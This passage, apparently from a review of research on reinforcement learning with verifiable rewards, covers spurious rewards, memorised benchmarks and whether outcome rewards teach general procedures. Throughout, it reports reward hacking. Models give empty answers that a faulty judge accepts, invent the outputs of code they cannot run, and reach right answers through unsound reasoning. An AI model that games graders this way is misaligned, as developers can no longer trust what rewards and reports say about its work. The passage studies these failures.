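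If reward training selects existing shortcuts, the shortcut should appear in the base model's outputs when enough are sampled. Models with different pretraining should also react differently to the same reward, and the base model, given many attempts, should solve nearly everything the trained model solves. If reward training creates new shortcuts, the trained model should do things that never appear in the base model's samples.

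Some of the evidence so far favours selection. In Zhang's experiment with weak code tests, the models already made most of the recurring errors before training, and in the equations for competing strategies, a strategy that starts with a share of zero stays at zero. But a behaviour that doesn't appear in 256 attempts could still have a true rate of about 1 percent, and a training run may draw hundreds of thousands of responses, enough to produce the behaviour many times at that rate.

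### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model can improve even when the reward contains no information about the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps of GRPO with different rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

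| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | the most common answer, only on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the random, incorrect and format rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. The selection hypothesis predicts this dependence on the model.

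Shao and colleagues traced part of the Qwen gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65.0 percent of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9 percent of the answers with code right, compared with 28.0 percent of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 percent for answers without code, but only 28.0 fits the overall score.) Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90 percent within 15 steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6 percent.

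If each method had kept its original accuracy, that rise would have brought the overall score to about 59 percent, accounting for nearly half of the gain from random rewards. The rest must have come from better results within each method, or from problems that suited code better than the average problem.

An experiment without any training supports the same explanation. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, so the model evidently had an ability that it didn't always use. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

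Code explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to responses containing Python, the format reward no longer helped, but the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that other habits, such as repeating less text, also matter. Wrong reference answers may also provide some useful information, since many are close to the right answer and rewarding responses that match them reinforces mostly correct reasoning.

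With the ground-truth reward, by contrast, code became more common at first and then less common as the model got better at solving problems in words. This is some evidence that an accurate reward did more than strengthen the habit that the random reward strengthened.

### Why would a coin flip help?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues object that random rewards shouldn't improve a model at all on average. Each response pushes the weights by *A* × *s*, where *A* is its advantage and *s* is the direction that raises its log probability fastest. When a coin decides the reward, *A* doesn't depend on the response, so

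average of (*A* × *s*) = (average of *A*) × (average of *s*) = 0

Oertell and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two methods designed to follow this average, RLoo and REBEL. Performance stayed flat under random rewards and rose only when correct answers were rewarded. With GRPO, random rewards improved the model in one run and made it worse in another. They also tested a choice between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not.

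One possible cause is clipping, which limits how far GRPO can change the model in one round of updates. Let *ρ* be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once *ρ* exceeds 1.2, but a negative advantage can still lower it. Below 0.8, the reverse happens. Under random rewards, the remaining updates move the token back towards its earlier probability whenever *ρ* is outside the limits.

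Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show why this favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before either limit takes effect. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can take effect and the bias is always upwards.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, they found no robust gain, although some runs improved by chance.

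Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction. But a small bias in one direction can build up over many updates, while larger changes in random directions tend to cancel out, so the training runs are better evidence against the clipping account than this comparison of sizes.

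Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more because random verdicts do them less damage. Consider a group of *G* responses, *n* of them right. Before division by the standard deviation, exact rewards would give the right responses a total advantage of

*n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*

Random rewards remove this same amount on average. It is small when nearly all responses are right, which fits the observation that training is steadier for strong models. But if random rewards remove the whole useful signal on average, the formula can't explain why those models improve.

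The mechanism therefore remains unsettled, but random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must draw on something the model had already learned.

### Memorised benchmark problems

Qwen may have already memorized some of the test problems. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving models only the first part of each problem to complete. Given "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power and correctly answered 7. The table shows the results when the models saw the first 60 percent of each problem. It includes the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer problem set.

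| Problem set | Model | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included many of the MATH-500 problems. A model with good general ability might guess an answer, but it would seldom guess the exact wording of half the questions.

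To test models on problems they couldn't have memorised, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions from fractions, squares, cubes and whole numbers up to 100. They ran separate experiments on 5-step and 10-step expressions, each time training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and testing it on 300. With an accurate reward, the model improved steadily and scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on 10-step problems. When only wrong answers earned the reward, performance collapsed.

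The accurate reward in this experiment also gave credit for near misses. If the true value is *b* and the model answers *a*, the reward is approximately

1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|/|*b*|, 1)

In one example problem, the answer is 8586.0004, and an estimate of 8500 earns 0.495, nearly half of the full reward. Wu and colleagues used this reward because exact answers with many decimals were too rare for training, but they also used it to measure improvement. The rising score could therefore reflect better estimates as well as more exact calculation.

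Random rewards may have produced no gain because the model had no memorised answers to retrieve, or because writing code without running it helps less with long decimal calculations than with MATH-500 problems. Shao and colleagues' results on competition problems offer a closer comparison. On AIME 2024, the random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than ground truth changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This fits the memorisation account, though each AIME set has only 30 problems.

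Chen and colleagues argue that memorisation can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because a stronger Llama model also improved with them. But that model had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and they report that both R1 and the original Llama showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500. So the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but the result doesn't rule out memorisation. The memorisation and code accounts are also compatible, since Wu and colleagues found Python code in some of the solutions that Qwen produced from partial questions.

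### The search for a retrieval circuit

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find where Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieves memorised answers. They compared the original model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They classed a question as "leaked" if the original model got it wrong and the trained version got it right.

The researchers copied MLP activity from the trained model into the original. Copying from layers up to 20 recovered much of the trained model's accuracy, but the recovery dropped sharply from layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt the network's internal state to it.

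They then reset the MLP weights in some of the trained model's layers to their original values. The table shows accuracy on the leaked questions from MATH-500 and MinervaMath, another benchmark.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Same, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Same, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Original | 78% | 50% |

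Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500, so these layers contribute to the gain. But the original model scored 78 percent on the leaked questions, and it would have scored close to zero if it reliably failed them. This suggests that it could usually solve many of them and happened to get them wrong when the researchers selected them. Training that only made the model more consistent would also correct its answers to such questions, without retrieving anything from memory.

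Layers 18 to 22 weren't sufficient for the gain either. When the researchers kept the trained weights only in those layers, accuracy on the leaked MinervaMath questions was 46 percent, below the original model's 50 percent.

In another intervention, Yan and colleagues strengthened or weakened ten neurons in a layer. At layer 18, strengthening them raised accuracy on the contaminated data by 4.4 points and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. They had selected the neurons partly because they favoured the tokens of the right answer, so the intervention could have this effect whether the model recalls the answer or works it out. The intervention had no systematic effect on LiveMathBench, which is better evidence that the circuit is specific to contaminated problems.

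A more selective version uses a classifier at layer 19 to flag suspicious questions and weakens neurons only for those. It flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions and none from LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. The model lost only 19 of its 128 right answers.

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but not in Llama, and limit their claim to the Qwen2.5 family. The experiments are good evidence that training on spurious rewards changed how the middle layers contribute to these answers, but weaker evidence that what they contribute is a memorised solution.

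### Does training add solutions the base model lacks?

Training with an accurate reward could still add abilities that the base model lacks. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, known as Limit-of-RLVR, compared base models with their trained versions. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the study found that training often raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt. But with many attempts, the base models solved about as many problems as the trained ones, and sometimes more.

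Selection can produce this pattern. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 60 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent. Training raises the first rate to 100 percent and lowers the second to 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 30.5 to 50 percent, but average pass@256 falls from 96 to 51 percent because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

Cai and colleagues found a similar result in five models tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary RLVR changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points. They then tried a method that repeats three steps:

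1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it solves rarely or never.
2. A teacher supplies worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the model learns from them by supervised training.
3. GRPO then makes the new ways of reasoning more reliable.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. Cai and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. But a teacher gives the model examples of successful reasoning before the reward strengthens anything. The result fits the selection hypothesis well, since reward alone added nothing at 256 attempts but helped once supervised training had supplied something to select.

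Other work reports that reward training alone can widen the range of solutions a model can reach. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a method that trains for longer, controls how far the model moves from its starting point and periodically resets that starting point. ProRL's developers report that the trained model found solutions they could not get by sampling the base model, with the largest gains on problems where the base model did badly.

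The measure is also in dispute, because a model can reach a right answer by luck given enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Tu and colleagues describe a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which also requires valid written reasoning and often shows larger gains from RLVR. They caution that the written reasoning may not match what the network computes.

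Guessing is less of a problem with the full sequences in Alam and Rastogi's scheduling experiment, where answer-only training raised pass@256 from 14 to 64 percent. Training did widen the range of problems the model could solve within 256 samples. But if every problem were equally hard, 14 percent would correspond to about one success in 1,700 attempts, or roughly one in each training update. Training could have made these rare successes common. At such low rates, whether training counts as creating a behaviour or selecting it depends mostly on how many samples someone draws.

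### The base model's habits decide

Two experiments that rewarded the word "python" had opposite results. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, Qwen3-1.7B made up the output of its code and its accuracy collapsed. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for including the word. After 20 steps, more than 99 percent of its answers contained code, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose at least as much as with the Python opening. The experiments used different tasks and models, but the opposite results make sense if the reward strengthened whatever each model tended to write along with "python".

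The effect of reward training also depended on existing habits in Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the mathematics model. Qwen2.5-7B initially used code in 92.2 percent of its answers, but those answers were right only 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for answers in words. The incorrect reward, which had made the mathematics model use more code, made this one use less. Switching from code to words accounted for 93.9 percent of its average gain across the rewards that changed its method.

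Chance also matters when a habit is rare. *Checking the Checkers* describes ten training runs with a model judge that sometimes wrongly accepted responses. Five collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, and this behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. Runs with the same judge can therefore end differently, depending on whether the model happens to produce the rewarded shortcut early enough.

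Before training, developers could sample the base model and measure how often each shortcut appears and how often the grader accepts it. This would identify common shortcuts that the reward is likely to strengthen. It would probably miss one that appears once in 100,000 responses, even though a long training run could make it common.

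## When does rewarding only the answer produce a general procedure?

If reward training mostly makes existing behaviors more common, it should be able to strengthen an algorithm as well as a shortcut. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that a small network can learn a general procedure from a reward that depends only on its final answer. Their result requires enough of the training problems to be short.

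### Following a chain

The task uses numbered points, called vertices, joined by one-way edges. The edges form two separate chains of equal length. The model receives all the edges in arbitrary order, followed by a starting vertex, and has to name the last vertex of the chain that contains it. With four vertices per chain, the chains might be:

- 3 → 7 → 1 → 5
- 8 → 2 → 6 → 4

The prompt would then list the edges as 2→6, 7→1, 8→2, 1→5, 3→7 and 6→4, and give 3 as the start. A model can solve this one edge at a time:

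1. The edge that starts at 3 leads to 7, so the model writes 7.
2. The edge that starts at 7 leads to 1, so it writes 1.
3. The edge that starts at 1 leads to 5, so it writes 5.

The response ends as soon as the model writes either final vertex, 5 or 4. The reward is 1 for 5 and 0 for 4, and earlier vertices in the response don't affect it.

One layer of attention is enough for each of these steps, because it only has to find the edge that starts at the current vertex and copy where that edge leads. Naming the last vertex immediately is harder, because each lookup needs the result of the one before and a network has a fixed number of layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that for any number of layers, there is a chain length at which no choice of weights brings one-step accuracy arbitrarily close to 100 percent. A deep network might still handle a chain of four vertices in one step. The proof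 relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about which problems shallow computations can solve.

A model therefore has to write out intermediate vertices to earn full reward on long chains, but it doesn't have to take the direct route. A model that stepped backwards most of the time, forwards occasionally and almost never onto the other chain would wander for a long time but still finish at the right vertex, and it would earn the same reward as a model that went straight there. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the direct route if the untrained model already steps forwards more often than backwards.

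### Why short examples help with long ones

A simplified calculation shows why the length of the examples matters. Suppose the model takes the correct next step with probability *p*, and otherwise jumps to a place from which it is equally likely to reach either end. If it starts *d* steps from the end, its chance of finishing at the right vertex is

*p*ᵈ + ½(1 − *p*ᵈ) = ½(1 + *p*ᵈ)

The table shows how much the reward rises when *p* improves from 50 to 60 percent.

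| Steps to the end | Chance of success, *p* = 50% | Chance of success, *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 50.05% | 50.30% |
| 20 | 50.00005% | 50.002% |

When the end is one step away, the improvement raises the average reward by 5 points. When it is 20 steps away, the improvement barely changes the average reward, because the model nearly always makes a wrong jump and then succeeds half the time by luck. But the model uses the same lookup at every step, so what it learns on short examples also helps with long ones. Once *p*, the chance that each jump is correct, reaches 95 percent, the chance of success from 20 steps away is 68 percent, and long examples give a useful signal too.

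The theorem makes this precise for chains of *n* vertices. If a share *c* of the training examples start within a fixed number of steps of the end, the probability of a correct step rises to at least 1 − *ε* within a training time that grows no faster than *n*²/(*cε*²). This holds from every starting vertex, including ones further from the end than any in training. If every training example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain (such as a tenth) away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

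The positive result also assumes that the training set has no examples of intermediate length, but Ran-Milo and colleagues suspect that only their method of proof requires this. The assumptions about the network matter more. It has a single layer without the usual nonlinear components, and its next step depends on the current vertex and the edges, with hardly any information about how far away the end is. It therefore couldn't learn to walk along short chains and guess on long ones, as a large language model could.

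In experiments with the same kind of network, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of the simplifying assumptions and started from random weights close to zero. Networks trained on examples of every length solved all the test problems with four vertices per chain, always by the direct walk. With 12 vertices per chain, they solved 99.3 percent of the problems, and 94.2 percent by the direct walk. When trained on 12-vertex chains with examples of at most four steps, the network solved every test problem by the direct walk, including problems with 11 steps.

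### Equations with 14 steps

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained two language models, each with about three billion weights, on systems of equations. Every variable is 0 or 1 and depends on at most two others. For example, if *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = (*x*₁ + 1) mod 2 and *x*₃ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) mod 2, then *x*₂ is 0 and *x*₃ is 1. The equations come in random order, and the depth of a problem is the longest chain of equations that leads to the requested variable. Training took 800 steps of GRPO, which rewarded the models for giving the right answer in the required format. The table shows their accuracy on problems of depth 14.

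| Depth of training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Models trained only on the hardest problems did little better than guessing, which would get about half right because every answer is 0 or 1. But models never trained on problems of that depth solved more than 90 percent of them.

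The formula for chains suggests a reason. If a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time and has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly after a mistake, working through 14 steps gives the right answer 52 percent of the time, barely more often than guessing. At depth 2, it gives the right answer 82 percent of the time, so it is rewarded clearly more often than guessing.

A mixed training set is also more varied, so Ran-Milo and colleagues compared two sets that each had three levels of difficulty. Qwen reached 96.8 percent when the levels included easier problems and 52.9 percent when all three were hard. However, training only on very simple problems also failed to prepare the models for the hardest ones.

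To find out which method Qwen had learned, the researchers used problems in which the relevant equations form a single chain. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of Qwen's correct solutions and judged that 98 traced the chain back from the requested variable to a known value, then calculated forwards. This is good evidence that Qwen writes out a general procedure when it succeeds, although the sample included no wrong answers.

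### When sound reasoning earns more

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They divide responses into those with sound written reasoning, meaning accurate and complete, and those without. Let *α* be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer and *β* the chance that unsound reasoning does. Their main assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that *α* is greater than *β*.

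If a share *s* of responses have sound reasoning, the average reward is *sα* + (1 − *s*)*β*. In a large group, the average advantages under GRPO are then

sound reasoning: (1 − *s*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

unsound reasoning: −*s*(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound reasoning has a positive average advantage whenever *α* is greater than *β*, so training makes it more common even though the grader never reads it. This is the replicator argument for an algorithm and a heuristic, applied to sound and unsound reasoning.

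Suppose 20 percent of responses have sound reasoning and get the right answer 90 percent of the time, while the rest get it 30 percent of the time. The average advantage is 0.97 for the sound responses and −0.24 for the rest. But unsound reasoning includes many methods. If one of them is a heuristic that is right 60 percent of the time, its average advantage is 0.36, because the average reward across all responses is 0.42. Training strengthens this heuristic too, until better methods have raised the average reward above 0.6.

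The assumption itself can also fail. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a base model's false beliefs may happen to lead to right answers, in which case training could reinforce unsound reasoning. Training can also reinforce guessing when a model makes so many mistakes in a long procedure that a quick guess is right more often.

To test their account, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, the measure that requires both a right answer and valid reasoning. If *D* of *G* sampled responses meet both conditions, the chance that at least one of *K* randomly chosen responses does is

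1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) / C(*G*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For example, suppose three of four responses have the right answer but only one has sound reasoning. Ordinary pass@2 is 100 percent, while CoT-Pass@2 is 50 percent.

They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on mathematics with RLVR. On the ordinary measure, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

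These results depend on the judgment of another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights and checked each chain of thought several times. Wen and colleagues reported results under strict, lenient and majority rules, and inspected some of the hardest cases themselves. Repeating the check reduces random errors but not consistent bias. Since the definition of sound reasoning includes completeness, a judge biased towards detailed solutions could mark down a base model's short but valid ones. The comparison is therefore moderate evidence that training improved the reasoning, and weaker evidence of how much it improved.

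Wen and colleagues also followed their own training run, in which the share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise early and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model was getting most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but a substantial share of those right answers still contained flawed reasoning. An outcome reward can't correct such flaws when every response in the group is right, because they all earn the same reward. In grokking, by contrast, weight decay could still favour the general method after the network had got every training answer right.

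### A few worked multiplications

A model can start with much more competence than its usual answers suggest. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on about 808,000 multiplication examples. Some included every step of long multiplication, and the rest gave only the product.

One experiment trained a model to multiply pairs of five-digit numbers, with the steps included in a quarter of the examples. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it got almost no products right. It usually left out the steps, because most of the training examples did. In some runs, however, when the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and got the product right when it did.

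GRPO with an exact-match reward quickly raised accuracy from nearly zero to about 100 percent on new pairs of numbers. The model had already learned long multiplication from the worked examples, so the reward only had to make the model use it. In contrast, the models that Bai and colleagues trained only on products failed to learn the middle digits even after long training.

Tsilivis and colleagues analysed the process on a simpler task, in which the model decides whether a list of bits has an odd or even number of ones. A model that keeps a running count can do this reliably, while a model that answers immediately is right half the time. Suppose each round of training keeps only the right answers and teaches the model to imitate them. The odds of a worked answer then change by the factor

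(accuracy with working) / (accuracy without working)

In this task the factor is 1/0.5 = 2. If worked answers start at 5 percent, their share rises to 9.5, 17.4, 29.6 and 45.7 percent over four rounds. Once the share passes one third, writing out the steps becomes the model's most likely choice. The proof uses a grader that checks the final answer and any steps the model writes, but in most of the experiments, checking only the final answer gave similar results.

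The tasks differ in how often a guess earns the reward. In multiplication, a random guess at a ten-digit product is right about once in 10 billion attempts, so a single round of rewarding correct answers would leave almost nothing but answers that were worked out.

The method failed when the model had not learned enough beforehand. When the numbers had seven digits and only 10 percent of the training examples showed working, the model didn't learn to multiply even in its worked answers, and the reward training that followed didn't help. Tsilivis and colleagues tested each model on numbers of the same length as those it had trained on, so the results don't show whether it could multiply longer ones.

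### One digit more than in pretraining

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) study the step to adding longer numbers. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on addition with every step written out, then rewarded it only for the right final result on slightly longer sums. The table shows the model's accuracy before the reward training, when both numbers have the same length.

| Longest numbers in pretraining | At that length | One digit more | Two digits more |
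|---|---|---|---|
| 7 digits | 98.9% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| 9 digits | 96.4% | 78.9% | 0.5% |
| 11 digits | 91.2% | 75.1% | 30.7% |
| 13 digits | 93.0% | 88.9% | 67.7% |

Most failures with one extra digit came from a few tokens where the model treated the number as shorter than it was. The written method lists the digits in brackets, separated by commas. For instance, a model pretrained on numbers of up to five digits closed the bracket after the fifth digit of a six-digit number instead of writing a comma and the last digit. It could carry out the rest of the procedure but had learned it for numbers of a familiar length.

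An outcome reward can correct this if the model sometimes writes the comma. The usual KL penalty works against it, because it pulls the model back towards the base model's choices, including the choice to close the bracket too early. Vassoyan and colleagues reduced the penalty where the base model was uncertain. They measured certainty on a scale from 0, when every token is equally likely, to 1, when only one is possible, and multiplied the penalty at each token by

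certainty¹⁵⁰

At a certainty of 0.999, the penalty keeps 86 percent of its strength, but at 0.9 it almost disappears. The model can therefore learn different outputs at the few uncertain tokens, while the penalty discourages changes to the rest of the procedure.

In the main test, a model pretrained on seven-digit numbers learned to add eight-digit numbers better with the changed penalty than with the standard one. In another comparison, with nine runs per setting, the changed penalty was only slightly better across a wide range of exponents, and the uncertainty was large. Models pretrained on longer numbers started with higher accuracy but tended to stop improving. Their remaining errors were more varied and included copying mistakes, and no single correction would have removed them.

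The reward therefore extended a procedure that the model had already learned. But the test used numbers of the same length as the reward training, so the model may have learned to handle one more digit without learning a procedure that works at every length.

### A good method that the model abandons

A model can also learn a general method and then stop using it when the problems change. Pang and Wang (2026) found this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, using puzzles about strings of digits. Each puzzle gives the Python code of a function and one of its outputs, and the model has to find several different inputs that produce that output.

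One of the functions replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, ignoring the sign, and compares the last digit with the first. If the input *ab* gives the output 22, *a* and *b* must differ by 2. The model can then choose a value for *a* and calculate *b*, which gives 20, 31, 42 and so on. Pang and Wang call this derivation. A model can instead guess complete inputs and run each one through the function, which they call enumeration.

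They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions. Each problem used an output of four to six digits and asked for two solutions. The grader ran the function on every submitted input, so it accepted only real solutions, and it did not count duplicates. The reward also included a small bonus for using the required format.

After 200 updates, the model scored about 91 percent on similar puzzles with six new functions and used derivation in 85 percent of its responses. Pang and Wang then made the puzzles harder in four ways:

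- The model had to find three to six solutions.
- The outputs had six to ten digits.
- The puzzles combined longer outputs with more solutions.
- The functions made the output one digit longer or shorter than the input.

Accuracy stayed above 80 percent when the puzzles only required more solutions. On the other three sets, the model used derivation in less than half of its responses. Accuracy fell to 6 percent when the functions changed the length of the string. In most failures, the model kept trying combinations of digits until it reached the length limit.

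This failure differs from the shortcuts that a lenient grader rewards, because the grader was right and the model usually used the better method on familiar puzzles. The single-layer network in Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof could hardly have failed this way. A larger model can learn to use a method under some conditions and not others, and you can't identify those conditions from a high training reward.

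Gemini 3.0 Flash classified the methods and agreed with the researchers on 96 of the 100 responses they checked by hand. Derivation is a broad category that includes any response that doesn't rely mainly on guessing complete inputs, so a response can count as derivation and still contain mistakes or leave out cases.

### Problems with one solution

Pang and Wang repeated the training with a different mixture of problems. Half now used functions for which every output has exactly one possible input. One such function reverses the digits and adds 1 to each, with 9 becoming 0. If the output is 47, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 36, and reversing that gives the input, 63.

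These problems resemble the test puzzles less, because they ask for only one solution. Yet accuracy on the functions that change the string's length rose from 6 to 25 percent, and the use of derivation rose from 48 to 92 percent. Accuracy on familiar puzzles stayed about the same. Two more pairs of runs, with different random seeds and training data, gave similar results.

The most likely reason is that guessing rarely succeeds on these problems. Of the 100 possible two-digit inputs, 16 give the output 22 under the function that takes differences, but only one gives 47 under the function that reverses and adds. When a six-digit problem has only one solution, a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. A model that works backwards through the function can usually find the input in a few steps.

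Two other changes support this explanation. Pang and Wang cut the maximum response length from about 8,000 to 5,000 tokens, which leaves less room for trial and error, and in a separate run they excluded certain digits from the solutions. Both changes made derivation more common on the harder puzzles. Adding more functions with several solutions did not have the same effect as the one-solution problems, so the benefit of those problems probably didn't come from variety alone.

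Pang and Wang also explain how an outcome reward can favour useful steps. At any point in a response, let *P* be the chance that the model will reach a right answer. If writing one more token raises *P* from 20 to 50 percent, that token has contributed 0.3. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but Pang and Wang show that with large groups, the average update is proportional to what it would be if each token were credited with its own contribution. Useless tokens appear in both successful and failed responses, so their credit tends to cancel out. Working out a digit from an equation rules out many inputs at once and raises *P* more than rejecting a single guess does.

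However, *P* depends on the training problems. If guessing often works on them, a lucky guess also raises *P* and earns credit. Training can favor derivation for the reason above, but the model may not use derivation on a different kind of puzzle.

Some evidence suggests that the two models selected a method at different times. Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict which method a model would use from its internal state. For the model trained only on puzzles with several solutions, the classifier did better than chance at the start of the reasoning, before the model had written anything about the function, whereas for the model trained on the mixture, it did so only after the model had analysed the function. The first model may therefore select its method partly by default, although predicting the choice doesn't show what causes it.

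When Pang and Wang raised the share of one-solution problems to three quarters, the model derived its answers even more often but was less accurate than with the equal mixture. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave fewer solutions than the puzzle required, probably because it had less practice finding several solutions. Even with the equal mixture, the model failed on about three quarters of the puzzles in which the length changes.

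The main comparison also uses only one base model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was neither too easy nor too hard for it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1 percent on familiar puzzles after training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8 percent after 20 steps, which left little to study. We don't know how often other models abandon a good method in this way.

### Choosing the training problems

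In all the successful experiments, the model made some correct attempts that the reward could reinforce, either because it could already carry out the procedure some of the time or because the problems were so short that even a nearly random model sometimes took the right steps. Easy problems help because a procedure with occasional errors is more likely to succeed when it has few steps.

But easy problems can also be easy to guess. In Alam and Rastogi's subsequence task, a fixed guess at the length would often be right for short lists, and the model rewarded only for the length learned little about finding the sequence. The best training problems are probably short ones with answers that are hard to guess. A three-step procedure with a 5 percent chance of error at each step succeeds at least about 86 percent of the time. Random guessing earns half the full reward on average when the answer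 is 0 or 1, but almost nothing when the answer can be any number from 0 to 999, so the procedure's advantage over guessing is about twice as large in the second case.

Before training, developers could sample a model's answers with and without written working to estimate how often it succeeds each way. Training on problems where the two rates are similar would do little to favor the procedure. Developers would still need to test whether the model keeps using the procedure after training, by giving it longer and differently posed problems and checking its method as well as its score.

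## Does grading the steps help?

A grader can check a model's method during training instead of afterwards. A process reward depends on the steps that lead to the answer, so ideally a lucky guess earns nothing. But the choice of which steps to reward matters. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the sorting step, their model wrote out the sorted list and stopped.

### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. One version learned from its own solutions, filtered only by whether the final answer was correct. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer.

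| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two versions were about equally accurate, but the first made more mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. In one example, someone uses 6 face masks a day and the problem asks about two days. The model multiplied by 2 because "there are 2 days in a day". The exact error rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters marked it, the rates are 7.9 percent for the first version and 4.8 percent for the second.

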